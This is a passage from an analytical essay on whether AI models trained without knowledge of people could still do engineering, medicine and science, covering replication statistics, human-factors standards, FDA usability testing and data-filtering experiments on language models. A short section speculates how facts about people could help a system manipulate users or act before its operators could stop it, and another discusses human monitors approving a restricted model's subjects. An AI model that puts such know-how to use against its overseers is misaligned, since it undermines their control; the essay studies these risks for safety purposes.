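R × [W + u(1 − W)] / {R × [W + u(1 − W)] + α + u(1 − α)}.

The table applies it to the same 1,100 hypotheses.

| Bias (u) | Power (W) | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
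|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 52.5 | 97.5 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60 | 240 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 92 | 240 | 28% |

A human-blind model with a lot of chemical knowledge might estimate R quite well for a set of proposed drugs, and it could calculate W from the size of each study. But u depends entirely on what researchers do. If the model left u out, its confidence in the findings in the third row would be two and a half times what it should be. It might also recommend larger studies, which would raise the share from 20% to 28%, whereas eliminating the bias would raise it to 50%.

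Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland replied in 2007 that Ioannidis had not shown that most findings are false. They agreed that many are less certain than readers think, but objected that his conclusion depended on how much bias he assumed, and that he treated all significant results alike, although some are much stronger evidence than others. In the example without bias, about 90% of significant findings would be true if the threshold were 0.001 instead of 0.05.

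In 2014, Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek used p-values from the abstracts of five leading medical journals to estimate the share of positive findings that were false, instead of assuming it. Their estimate was only 14%. Critics, including Ioannidis, replied that authors choose which results go into an abstract. The method also assumes that the p-values of false findings are spread evenly below 0.05, which would not be true if researchers adjusted their analyses until their p-values fell just below 0.05.

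Repeating the studies is a more direct test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The tests used new data or existing data that the original authors had not used. For about half of the papers (49.3%), they gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the new tests.

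The work was part of SCORE, a project involving 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The New York Times (2026) describes two earlier projects with similar results. One matched the original result for 39% of 100 psychology papers, and the other confirmed fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology.

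The SCORE researchers also checked every outcome in a sample of 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of the claims were significant. Honest reporting could produce such a figure only if nearly all the hypotheses were true and nearly all the studies were powerful enough to confirm them. Those conditions are hard to reconcile with a replication rate of one half.

Selecting for significance also inflates reported effects, even if nobody does anything wrong. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant positive correlation will be at least about twice the true value.

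A failed replication does not always mean the original finding was false. The new studies were nearly certain to detect effects as large as the original ones, but could miss much smaller ones. Of the 83 or so papers that failed to replicate, 16 gave a significant result in the opposite direction when retested. Chance alone would have produced about two, so some effects were probably real but different in the new group of people. The estimated success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of 13 definitions of success the researchers used.

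A human-blind model could learn to multiply every published effect by 0.4, the ratio of the two medians. This would be better than taking papers at face value, but it would shrink solid findings too much and false ones too little. The 0.4 ratio also comes from the social sciences, and the right discount for a paper on steel may be very different.

### Rules for a treatment that cannot be disguised

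Many of these safeguards are rules that researchers can follow without a theory of why people fool themselves, such as randomising, blinding and preregistering (publishing their plan before they see the data). A human-blind model could follow them too, and might do so more faithfully than scientists do. It could assign patients by computer, hide a number from the physicists and reject any analysis that was not in the plan.

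But people have to carry out most of these rules. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in leading medical journals with those registered in advance, and only nine trials had reported everything correctly. The protocol for the second MDMA trial correctly defined an adverse event as any medical occurrence, whether or not the drug had caused it, but the staff left out euphoria because their training slides gave a different definition. A reviewer had to know that people abuse drugs for effects they enjoy to notice that the slides mattered.

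Researchers can also follow a rule strictly when it does little good. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials and found that 44 reported blind assessors. In half of the 52, however, the main measure was a questionnaire that patients filled in themselves. These patients were in effect the assessors, and they could hardly be unaware of the months of therapy they had just been through.

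When participants can recognise a treatment, the trial's designer has to choose a control that they might mistake for the real drug, instead of simply specifying a placebo. In July 2026 the FDA finalised its guidance on trials of psychedelic drugs. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Psychedelics*, reports that the guidance suggests a lower dose of the same drug, or another drug with some of the same mental effects. It also advises companies not to enrol too many previous users.

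Lykos and the FDA had considered a low-dose group before the main trials. In earlier studies, some people who took 25 or 30 mg of MDMA became more anxious and found the sessions hard to tolerate. Seven people on 30 mg improved less than a group of eight in another study, who had the same therapists but took an inert placebo. Both groups were tiny, but if the pattern is real, a low dose would make it harder to guess who had received the full dose, but it would also make the control group do worse, so the full dose would look better than it is. The choice of control therefore depends on how a slightly drugged, anxious person would feel and what they would conclude about their treatment.

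## Supplying facts about people as standards, tables and user tests

To choose a control for an MDMA trial, a researcher has to imagine how an anxious person on a low dose would feel, but engineers can often look up what they need to know about people. An engineer who cuts an access hatch in a generator looks up the size of a large hand and adds room for a glove, without needing a theory about the mechanics who will use the hatch. If a human-blind model could get its facts about people in the same way, its developers could leave psychology out of its training and still ask it to design machines that people can use. This is probably the strongest argument that technical knowledge can be separated from knowledge of people, because engineers already work like this.

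### Hatches, levers and control rooms

Many of these facts are in MIL-STD-1472, the US military's standard for equipment that people operate and repair. The edition in PPI's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* requires an access opening to admit the hand and arm of a 95th percentile man in the clothing needed for the job. FAA's *Anthropometry and biomechanics* (2009) has tables of arm, hand and thumb strength for 5th percentile men, so a designer can choose a lever that about 95% of men could move. The DoD HFE TAG, a US military advisory group on human factors, condensed the main figures into a portable booklet of tables, graphs and pictures. A human-blind model could use the booklet much as it would a table of steel strengths.

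Other rules in the standard are harder to apply. The edition in PPI's *Human Engineering* (1999) requires designers to keep workload and mental processing within the operators' capabilities, which cannot be checked by measuring dimensions. According to the foreword to the same edition, in the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999), specialists still have to interpret the rules and solve problems the standard does not cover. That edition had 219 pages, and the current one, from 2020, has 456 according to Document Center's *Human Engineering*.

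Nuclear regulators use guidelines in a similar way. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) lists what the NRC's staff should look for in a control room's displays and controls, and the staff check each design against it. But the NRC also reviews the applicant's whole human factors programme, and interface design is only one of the programme's twelve elements. Others include task analysis, staffing, training and a review of what went wrong at earlier plants, so an applicant whose control room met every guideline could still fail the review.

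### How long it takes to reach a button

A formula can replace a whole table of measurements. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Fitts found a simple relationship between the time a person takes to reach a target and the target's distance and size. In its usual modern form, Fitts's law is

T = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1),

where T is the time, D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits. Researchers find a and b by timing people with a particular device. For a computer mouse, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware got a = 0.23 seconds and b = 0.169 seconds per bit in a 1993 experiment.

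Suppose a nurse controls several infusion pumps from a computer, and the "Stop" button is 1 cm wide and 15 cm from the pointer. The difficulty is log₂(16) = 4 bits, so the nurse needs about 0.23 + 4 × 0.169 = 0.91 seconds. Widening the button to 5 cm reduces the difficulty to 2 bits and the time to 0.57 seconds. Moving the 1 cm button to 3 cm from the pointer would have the same effect, because the time depends only on the ratio of distance to width.

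A human-blind model could lay out the whole screen with this formula. It would predict how quickly the nurse could press "Stop", but not whether the nurse would realise the pump needed stopping.

### Fifteen people from each group

When nobody has measured what a designer needs to know, the manufacturer can watch people use the product. The FDA considers three steps essential for medical devices. Manufacturers identify the hazards that come from use, remove or reduce them, and then test the final design with representative users. The international standard IEC 62366-1, published as IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), divides the work more finely:

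1. Describe the intended users, uses and surroundings.
2. Identify the parts of the interface that affect safety, and the use errors people might make.
3. Identify known and foreseeable hazards.
4. Describe the situations in which a use error could lead to harm.
5. Choose which of these situations to include in the final test.
6. Specify the interface.
7. Plan the evaluations.
8. Design and build the interface, testing it along the way.
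9. Test the finished interface.

A human-blind model could do most of the sixth step and the building in the eighth. The IEC's introduction supports this division of work by describing interface design as needing a "different process and skill set" from technical implementation. The second and fourth steps would be much harder for the model because they require thinking of the errors before listing them.

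For the final test, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so at least 30 for a device used by both nurses and patients. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists three changes, none of which concerns sample size.

The figure of 15 is based partly on a 2003 experiment in which Laura Faulkner had 60 people test a piece of software. Faulkner then drew smaller groups from the 60 and counted how many of the known problems each group had found. The last column of the table is a separate calculation, which assumes every user is equally likely to make the error.

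| People in the test | Problems found, average group | Problems found, worst group | Chance of seeing an error that 1 user in 100 makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% | 10% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% | 14% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% | 26% |

Testing with fifteen people is enough to find most common problems but will probably miss a rare one, even if it could kill someone. The FDA notes that real users differ in how likely they are to make an error, and that the test is meant to show why errors happen, not how often.

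Much of the FDA's advice on user tests is meant to keep manufacturers from misleading themselves. A manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part. Nobody should coach the participants, tell them to read the manual or ask them to think aloud. If real users would receive training, participants should get the same training and then wait, sometimes an hour and sometimes days, to give them time to forget some of it.

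In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. An observer can see the mistake but not why they made it. In interviews, the three say the on-screen options confused them, and two other participants who made no error mention the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, tests it again and finds no errors. A human-blind model could have redesigned the screen if someone had told it which options people mixed up.

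In another of the FDA's examples, several people testing a blood glucose meter do not disinfect their finger before pricking it. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA thinks further changes to the interface would be unlikely to help.

### A permitted class of human models

Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, which could use only an approved class of models, would have used knowledge of people in a similarly limited form. Arbital compares it to the psychology of B. F. Skinner's followers, who studied behaviour and avoided discussing what went on inside the head. Fitts's law would be an obvious candidate for approval because it predicts hand movements from two constants and is too simple to be a mind that might suffer.

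Besides approving the models, the developers would need a reliable way to tell when the system was modelling a person, or something that people partly affect. Even an approved table of hourly traffic counts would be a hard case because, like the transit table, it reveals a daily routine.

In one version of the proposal, human monitors approve each new subject. Arbital warns that this would take a lot of vigilance, particularly if the system tried to model people in a new area once a second. That would produce 86,400 requests a day, and if each took ten minutes to check, the developers would need 1,800 monitors working eight-hour shifts. A fixed library of tables would be much easier to manage, because the monitors could check it in advance and refuse everything else.

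Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the proposal would make AI less useful, and he doubted that it would make AI much safer. He thought the idea was not worth considering until researchers had run out of urgent things to think about. He believed developers would accept such a large loss of performance only if every reasonable way of controlling AI had failed and either the world, or one group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated.

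Standards and tables partly address the objection about usefulness. A model that can look up hand sizes and movement times loses less usefulness than one that knows nothing about people, though it would still have to compete with systems whose knowledge of people isn't restricted. Standards and tables don't address the doubt about safety, because a booklet of hand sizes would not change a system's bad goals.

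### What survives being put in a table

Body measurements can be supplied very well in tables. A listed hand width is equally accurate whether or not the model using it was trained on novels, and hand width stays the same when an engineer enlarges a hatch. Statistics on human responses and errors transfer almost as well if the conditions match, as with the 2.5-second reaction time used in road design.

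Behaviour under incentives is less dependable, which economists explain with the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, governments compared policies using models fitted to how consumers and firms had behaved in the past. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people base their decisions partly on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the figures in the model used to predict its effects.

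One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. An earlier study had implicitly assumed that firms never expected the credit but, once they had it, expected to keep it for ever. Lucas kept the firms, the equipment and the size of the credit the same, but assumed that firms expected to go five years without the credit on average and then have it for one. He calculated that they would hurry to buy equipment while the credit lasted, making its effect about 4.5 times as large. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would probably reduce this number somewhat.

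The same may be true of hospital warnings. The rate at which clinicians override infusion pump warnings is a good predictor of what they will do next month with the same pumps, but it is little help in predicting what they would do if an engineer removed most of the false alarms that encourage overriding. Lucas likewise accepted that economic models could make good short-term forecasts, but objected to using them to compare policies.

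Lucas suggested treating figures for people's behaviour as dependent on the policy. For the pumps, this would mean adding a column to the table and listing a separate override rate for each false-alarm rate. Someone would have to measure those override rates on wards with different alarms, and the table would still cover only the arrangements tested. He also thought people's responses would be predictable only if they understood the new rules, so governments that wanted good forecasts would have to take citizens "into their confidence". A hospital could do the same by explaining new alarms to its nurses before turning them on.

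Economists disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. In a 1995 review, Neil Ericsson and John Irons found almost no evidence that it had undermined real economic models. The highways that filled with new traffic are a clearer case of figures that changed with the policy.

Beliefs and intentions hardly fit in a table. A device with 20 settings that can each be on or off has 1,048,576 states, and what a nurse believes about the device can differ in each. It also depends on what the nurse saw a minute ago and which device the nurse's last hospital used. The test of the infusion line showed what five people thought about one screen, but it would help little in predicting what they would think of the next one.

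### Choosing the right table

Even with good tables, a designer has to decide which one applies. If a designer took the letter size for a blood glucose meter from a table for soldiers, many of the meter's owners could not read it. Diabetes can damage the eyes and nerves, as the FDA notes. A human-blind model with medical knowledge could infer this problem from the disease, but it might miss that patients would share a meter with an elderly parent or use it in a dark car. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it relied on a standard assumption about how pilots would respond, which did not hold for that aircraft.

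Designers can also go wrong by looking up one factor at a time. MacKenzie and Ware tested what happens when the pointer lags behind the mouse. They found that each bit of difficulty then takes longer, so that

T = 0.23 + (0.169 + 1.03 × L) × difficulty,

where L is the lag in seconds. With a lag of 0.225 seconds, reaching the 5 cm "Stop" button takes an extra 0.46 seconds, and reaching the 1 cm button takes an extra 0.93. A designer who measured the effect of the lag on the large button and added it to the time for the small one would predict 1.37 seconds instead of 1.83. Here a better formula solves the problem, but only because somebody tested both factors together. With ten factors at three levels each, there would be 59,049 combinations to test.

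Standards bodies recognise a similar problem with body measurements. A draft ISO standard lists percentiles for single measurements but explicitly does not cover the shortcomings of using them when several measurements matter at once. BSI, the British standards body, offers a separate standard on methods for working with several measurements together.

A new product may have no table of facts about its users, so its maker may have to test it with them. In May 2026 the FDA published guidance on when manufacturers must submit new user tests, and its staff gave examples in FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The maker of a simple spring-loaded lancet for drawing a drop of blood does not need to submit a new test, because people already use similar lancets for the same purpose. A company that replaces the monochrome screen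 of an implanted pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen does need to submit one, because the pump's interface is complex, it has a history of use errors, and the change affects tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

The FDA's rule illustrates that existing facts about users carry over to a new design when the interface, users and surroundings stay much the same, and help less the more inventive the design is. Whether these are similar enough is still a matter of judgement. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, asks whether a record of safe use with similarly complex interfaces would justify skipping a test, and expects companies and the FDA to disagree about such cases.

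### Leaving the people to a human expert

The developers of a human-blind model could reply that the model does not have to do this part of the work. A human expert could choose the tables, run the tests and give the model plain requirements, such as disabling the flush button while the line is connected. Many companies already divide the work between engineers and usability specialists.

User research would still take time if a model sped up the technical work. Suppose a project needs 30 weeks of technical work and 10 weeks of user research. A model that did the technical work ten times as fast would cut the total from 40 weeks to 13. Even if it did that work instantly, the project would still take 10 weeks, a quarter of the original time. If a late test revealed a fault in the basic layout, the team would have to repeat some of the user research.

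According to Nuclear Engineering International, many nuclear engineering organisations do not deal with problems in the interface between people and machines until late in development, when changes are usually too expensive. Engineers who know something about people can at least notice some of these problems as they draw, while a model that lacks this knowledge would depend on the expert to point them out.

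Handing over facts also introduces errors. If an expert supplies 40 facts about users, and each has a 98% chance of arriving correctly, there is only a 45% chance that all 40 do. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software produced thruster data in pound-force seconds while another's was written for newton-seconds. A person who read that drivers take 25 seconds to brake would suspect a missing decimal point, but a model with no other information about people might design a road using that figure.

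Developers would also have to decide how much the expert may tell the model. An instruction to move a button reveals very little about people, whereas transcripts of the interviews would show the model how several users interpreted a screen and why it confused them. The transcripts would probably lead to a better design, but after enough projects the model might no longer be very human-blind.

### What would help a system manipulate people

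The facts about people that engineers need most often are mostly the least useful for manipulation. For example, knowing the width of a hand would probably not help a system persuade anyone.

Statistics on how people respond are slightly more useful. A company that wants people to accept its terms can make the "Decline" button small and distant, but in the earlier example, Fitts's law predicts that shrinking the button from 5 cm to 1 cm delays a user by only a third of a second. A table of reaction times might help a system act before its operators could stop it, but the system could also just act as fast as possible, which requires no knowledge of people.

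Facts about habits could do more harm. A system given the fact that clinicians dismiss nearly all pump warnings could hide a dangerous setting behind one more warning, even without information about why they dismiss them. These facts also transfer worst, so a developer might reasonably leave them with the human expert.

A model of what people believe and want is the most dangerous kind. In an experiment published in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. When GPT-4 received a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, its advantage was smaller and could have been chance.

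The personal facts would fit in one row of a table, but GPT-4 could use them because it had already learned from human writing what people of different ages and politics tend to find convincing. A human-blind model could make little use of the same row. Anyone approving tables for such a model would therefore have to consider what other information it had, including all the tables they had approved before.

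## What experiments on language models show about separating technical from human knowledge

No published experiment seems to have removed knowledge of people from a language model's training text and then measured its skill at engineering, medicine or science. The closest studies remove some other subject, such as medicine or biology, and test how well the model handles the remaining subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about models that lack knowledge of people.

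Researchers have also trained models on one subject from the start. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) describes a small model that learned from 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of neuroscience text and matched experts at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. It apparently didn't need general text such as novels or social media. But neuroscience papers contain a lot of information about volunteers, patients and their behaviour, so the model still learned a lot about people.

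### Removing medicine and keeping biology

The most informative filtering experiment comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Medicine was the forget domain, and biology was the most closely related retain domain. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on educational web pages, and compared an unfiltered version with three kinds of filtering:

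- Document filtering discards a whole page if a classifier labels it medical.
- Loss masking keeps the page, but the model gets no training in predicting the medical tokens.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model can't read it.

The two token methods exist because medical facts also appear in documents about other subjects. About 77% of the documents contained at least some medical tokens. The document filter discarded 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. It therefore removed a lot of useful text and still left medical facts scattered through the rest.

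All three kinds of filtering lowered the largest models' scores to near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the US licensing exam. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not fall noticeably. On open questions about health, models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, one of them listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, which suggests it had learned a good deal about people but not that bacteria cause the disease.

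Rathi and Radford also measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. An unfiltered model could have matched the medical loss of their largest token-removal model with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and that of their largest document-filtered model with about 1/30. Because they increased the training text in proportion to the size of the model, computing power grew roughly with the square of the size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which is 84 times smaller (√7,000 ≈ 84). For document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 330 million parameters.

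The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging for filtering large models. In another test with 521-million-parameter models, the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering reduced performance on medicine equally, token filtering reduced performance on biology less. Stricter filters still made the models somewhat worse at everything.

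### How far the damage spreads

Exam scores can hide lost knowledge in small models, because these models often score near chance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a more sensitive measure, based on the probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer. The table shows how much the loss on such questions rose in models with about a billion parameters, compared with an unfiltered model. Suppression, which they added, periodically trains the model to predict medical documents less well.

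| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Rise in biology ÷ rise in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 35% |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 33% |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 14% |

By this measure, biology lost about a third as much as medicine under either kind of filtering alone, which is more than expected from the exam scores. General subjects lost 2 to 4% as much as medicine. Each model was trained only once, so the small differences in the general column may be due to chance, but the difference between biology and the general subjects is large.

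Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, saw a similar pattern when they filtered biology out of the Wikipedia articles used to train a small model. A weak filter took out only the articles labelled as biology, while a strict one also took out those on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contained more biology. The strict filter removed the model's knowledge of biology more thoroughly but did more harm to its knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Both filtered models were slightly better than the unfiltered one in history, geography and culture, because the same amount of training covered fewer subjects.

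In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the largest models in this group, with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strong filter discarded the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. They found no apparent loss in general knowledge outside biology, physical common sense or reasoning about everyday situations. This supports separability, but the subject they removed was much narrower than medicine, let alone all knowledge of people.

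In these experiments, a filter most harms the subjects closest to the one it removes. Some engineering is far from psychology, and a model that calculates the stress in a beam would probably lose little if its developers filtered out facts about people. The layout of an infusion pump's keypad is at least as close to human factors as biology is to medicine, so the loss there could be large. A strict filter would also have to remove economics, management, product design and much of safety engineering, because they are full of facts about people.

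### Why people are harder to filter out than medicine

Rathi and Radford deliberately left psychology, mental illness, public health, pregnancy and childcare out of their definition of medicine. Their models could still learn about people from text on those subjects and from other text on the web, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about what happens when a model lacks knowledge about people.

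Medicine also has its own vocabulary, so a classifier can learn that "catheter" and "thrombus" are medical words. Facts about people, however, often reach engineers as constants, warnings and worked examples. A driver's reaction time, for example, may appear only as the number 2.5, with nothing to mark it as a fact about people. Most web pages contain a little medicine, but even more must contain something about people. If only one sentence in 50 in engineering text mentioned people, and these sentences were spread at random, a document of 200 sentences would have about a 2% chance of containing none (0.98²⁰⁰). A filter that removed every document mentioning people would therefore discard nearly all engineering documents of that length.

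Token removal would keep the library but leave gaps in it, and a capable model might fill them. If a road design manual lists a stopping distance of 566 ft at 60 mph, and the model can work out that braking takes 345.5 ft, then the missing reaction time is

t = (566 − 345.5) / (1.47 × 60) = 2.5 seconds.

To keep that figure from the model, the developers would also have to remove the table of distances. They would need a very accurate classifier too. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective. A filter for text about people would presumably be less accurate to begin with than one for medical text, because labelers would often disagree about whether a sentence on handrails is about people.

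Knowledge of minds may also be tied to the ability to understand language. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models on theory of mind (working out what others believe, want or feel) and pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.68), and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did. The researchers also experimented on the models' internal workings and found what they call suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms.

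If that is right, a filter that prevented a model from understanding beliefs could also make it worse at understanding instructions. An engineer who writes "the bracket keeps cracking near the weld" wants a better bracket but doesn't ask for one. But a correlation across models doesn't prove that one ability depends on the other, and developers could avoid part of the problem by writing requests as formal specifications.

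One result is more encouraging for human-blind models. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. They suspect it had learned to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. Developers might similarly teach a human-blind model to pass questions about people to an expert. This would work best when a question is plainly about people. A request for the length of a hill crest would look like ordinary geometry, and the model would probably answer it.

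### When a model learns what others believe

A developer might hope to keep a model from learning about minds by stopping training early or by removing the few texts that teach it. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on both ideas using the false belief test, which psychologists developed for young children. In one version, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study without Ed seeing. A model passes if it predicts that Ed will look in the hall. Designers need the same skill to foresee a nurse's mistaken belief about a pump.

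Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and copies of the models saved throughout training. The models learned grammar within the first 25 billion tokens, but one of them took at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on false-belief tests. The study's main text gives a different comparison (0.05% of training against 12.5%), so the exact gap is unclear, but by either account the models learned grammar at least ten times sooner.

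That delay does not show that developers could stop in time, because the study did not measure technical skill, which may appear just as late. Removing the test from the training data would not be enough either. The researchers searched that data and found none of their 192 test items, so the models had learned to pass from other text, though perhaps partly from similar stories.

What they had learned was also unreliable. At the end of pretraining, the largest model got 98% of false belief items right when the question used the word "thinks", as in "Ed thinks the keys are in the…". But when Ed had watched Seana move the keys, and so knew where they were, the model scored only 35% with the same wording. It seems to have learned that people usually write "thinks" about someone who is wrong. When the question used "goes to get the keys" instead, the model scored 83% with the false belief and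 75% with the true one. A general model can therefore misjudge a simple belief even after training on a vast amount of text about people, so a comparison with human-blind models should not assume that it gets beliefs right.

### How general models do at human factors work

Researchers have tested general models on some of the tasks that would be hardest for a human-blind model. In 2023 Yi Qi and colleagues had ChatGPT analyze the hazards of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, using STPA, a method based on Nancy Leveson's view of accidents as a loss of control. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use alone, but with careful human guidance it could produce better results than human experts.

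Results from studies of usability review differ more widely. Guilherme Guerino and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o screenshots of a website that experts had already reviewed. It found only 21.2% of the problems the experts had found, but it also found 27 new ones and reported several that did not exist. Ruican Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate review method around a language model and tested it on two apps. It found 73% and 77% of the known problems, while five experienced reviewers found 57% and 63%.

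The low figure is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems. Morten Hertzum and Niels Jacobsen reported in 2001 that the average agreement between any two usability reviewers of the same product ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies they examined, so another human expert might not have matched Guerino's experts closely either. Screenshots also show a page's layout much better than how it feels to use, and GPT-4o had the most trouble with problems of control, flexibility and efficiency. Zhong's method was likewise strong on layout and weaker on problems that involved several screens.

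Both studies counted a problem as real if reviewers said it was. A better study would compare the models' lists with what happened in tests with real users, like the ones the FDA recommends. Language models used for human reliability analysis also need to be tested against what people actually do. In 2024, Xingyu Xiao and colleagues described a system that combines a language model with the NRC's data on human error to estimate base error rates. It did well on established datasets, but predicting how actual crews behave, as analysts had to do in the Halden study, is harder.

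Newer, more capable models would probably score higher on these tests. The larger problem for judging separability is that all the tested models had learned about people, so a score of 77% does not show how much the result depended on that knowledge. For example, a model might spot a button that is too small by applying a layout rule alone.

### What licensing exams count as competence

Professional exams give a rough estimate of how much recognised technical competence is explicitly about people. In the United States, engineers usually begin the licensing process with the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam, which has 110 questions and a separate version for each branch. Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in several steps. The figures below come from the exams' published outlines, which date from 2020 for the FE.

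| Exam | Topics explicitly about people | Share of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| FE Mechanical | Ethics and professional practice | 4–5% |
| FE Civil | Ethics and professional practice | 4–5% |
| FE Industrial and Systems | Human factors and safety, work design, ethics | 17–26% |
| USMLE Step 1 | Behavioural sciences | 10–15% |
| USMLE Step 2 CK | Ethics, professionalism, patient safety | 10–15% |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that a human-blind model could answer most of a mechanical engineering exam and would miss perhaps an eighth of a medical one. They may overstate the loss in one respect, because a model could answer some ethics questions by looking up a professional code.

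But the outlines mostly undercount questions that depend on facts about people, because they classify questions by subject and not by the facts involved. The civil engineering exam has another 9 to 14 questions on transportation, which includes stopping distances and traffic. If all of those depended on a figure about people, the share would rise from 4–5% to 12–18%. Exam questions also tend to supply such figures. A candidate who reads "assume a reaction time of 2.5 seconds" only has to use the number, whereas an engineer at work has to remember to account for reaction time. Medical questions likewise supply the patient's symptoms.

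The share of questions about a topic also doesn't measure the share of harm that comes from getting it wrong. The decimal key was a tiny part of the infusion pump that delivered ten times the ordered rate, and an exam on the whole pump might not have included a question about it.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

A direct test would start with three models of the same size, trained for the same length of time. Developers would train the first on ordinary text. They would remove text about people from the second model's training data, and an equal amount of other text, with a similar mix of websites, textbooks and articles, from the third's. The third model is necessary because removing text about people would discard so much that the second model might get worse simply from having less training data.

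The researchers would then write test questions in several fields and label each one by the grade of human knowledge it needs. Each field would also have control questions about physics alone. For road design, the set might include:

| Knowledge needed | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical only | How far does a car travel while braking from 60 mph at 11.2 ft/s²? |
| Measurements of the body | How high above the road are most drivers' eyes? |
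| Statistics of response | How long do drivers take to brake for an unexpected object? |
| Incentives and habits | What happens to traffic after a city adds a lane? |
| Beliefs and intentions | Which of two signs would make drivers think that their lane ends? |

Two people should label each question separately, and the researchers should report how often the two labels agreed. Tests of reasoning about false beliefs and persuasion would show whether the filter had removed the model's knowledge of people. If the filtered model still passed those tests, a good engineering score would not show how well a model without that knowledge can do engineering.

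Suppose, with invented numbers, that the third model correctly answers 80% of the physical questions and 70% of the questions about people, while the filtered model correctly answers 76% and 40%. Filtering lowers the score by 4 points on the physical questions and 30 points on the questions about people, so 26 points of the loss are specific to people. If each question has four possible answers, guessing gives 25%, so the filtered model keeps (76 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 93% of the third model's above-chance performance on the physical questions.

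The 4-point difference on the physical questions matters as much as the 26-point difference. If the true difference were zero, the result would support Garrabrant's hope that a model can be good at physics without modelling people. A large drop on the physical questions would support Shah's view that a scientific reasoner needs to learn from human reasoning. An exam the length of the FE would almost certainly be too short to detect a 4-point difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the researchers would need about 1,700 physical questions if they treated the two models' answers as independent, or fewer if they compared the models question by question.

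The models would also have to be large enough to have some engineering skill to lose. Rathi and Radford found that models below 1.8 billion parameters, even unfiltered ones, were too weak for medical exams to be informative. Smaller versions of the experiment could use Glarou and Jaggi's more sensitive measure.

Multiple-choice questions would still miss the most common danger, which is that a model's design fails to account for people at all. The researchers should therefore also set open design tasks, such as "design the crest of this hill" or "lay out this pump's controls", and have experts mark the results without knowing which model produced them.

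The last step would be to repeat the test with the missing facts in the prompt, as tables and short notes. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer. If tables restored the filtered model's scores on body measurements and response times but not on habits and beliefs, developers would know which facts they could safely supply later and which a model has to learn in training. On the open tasks, the researchers could give the model a library of tables without pointing to the right one, and see whether it looked up the driver's reaction time before it drew the hill.
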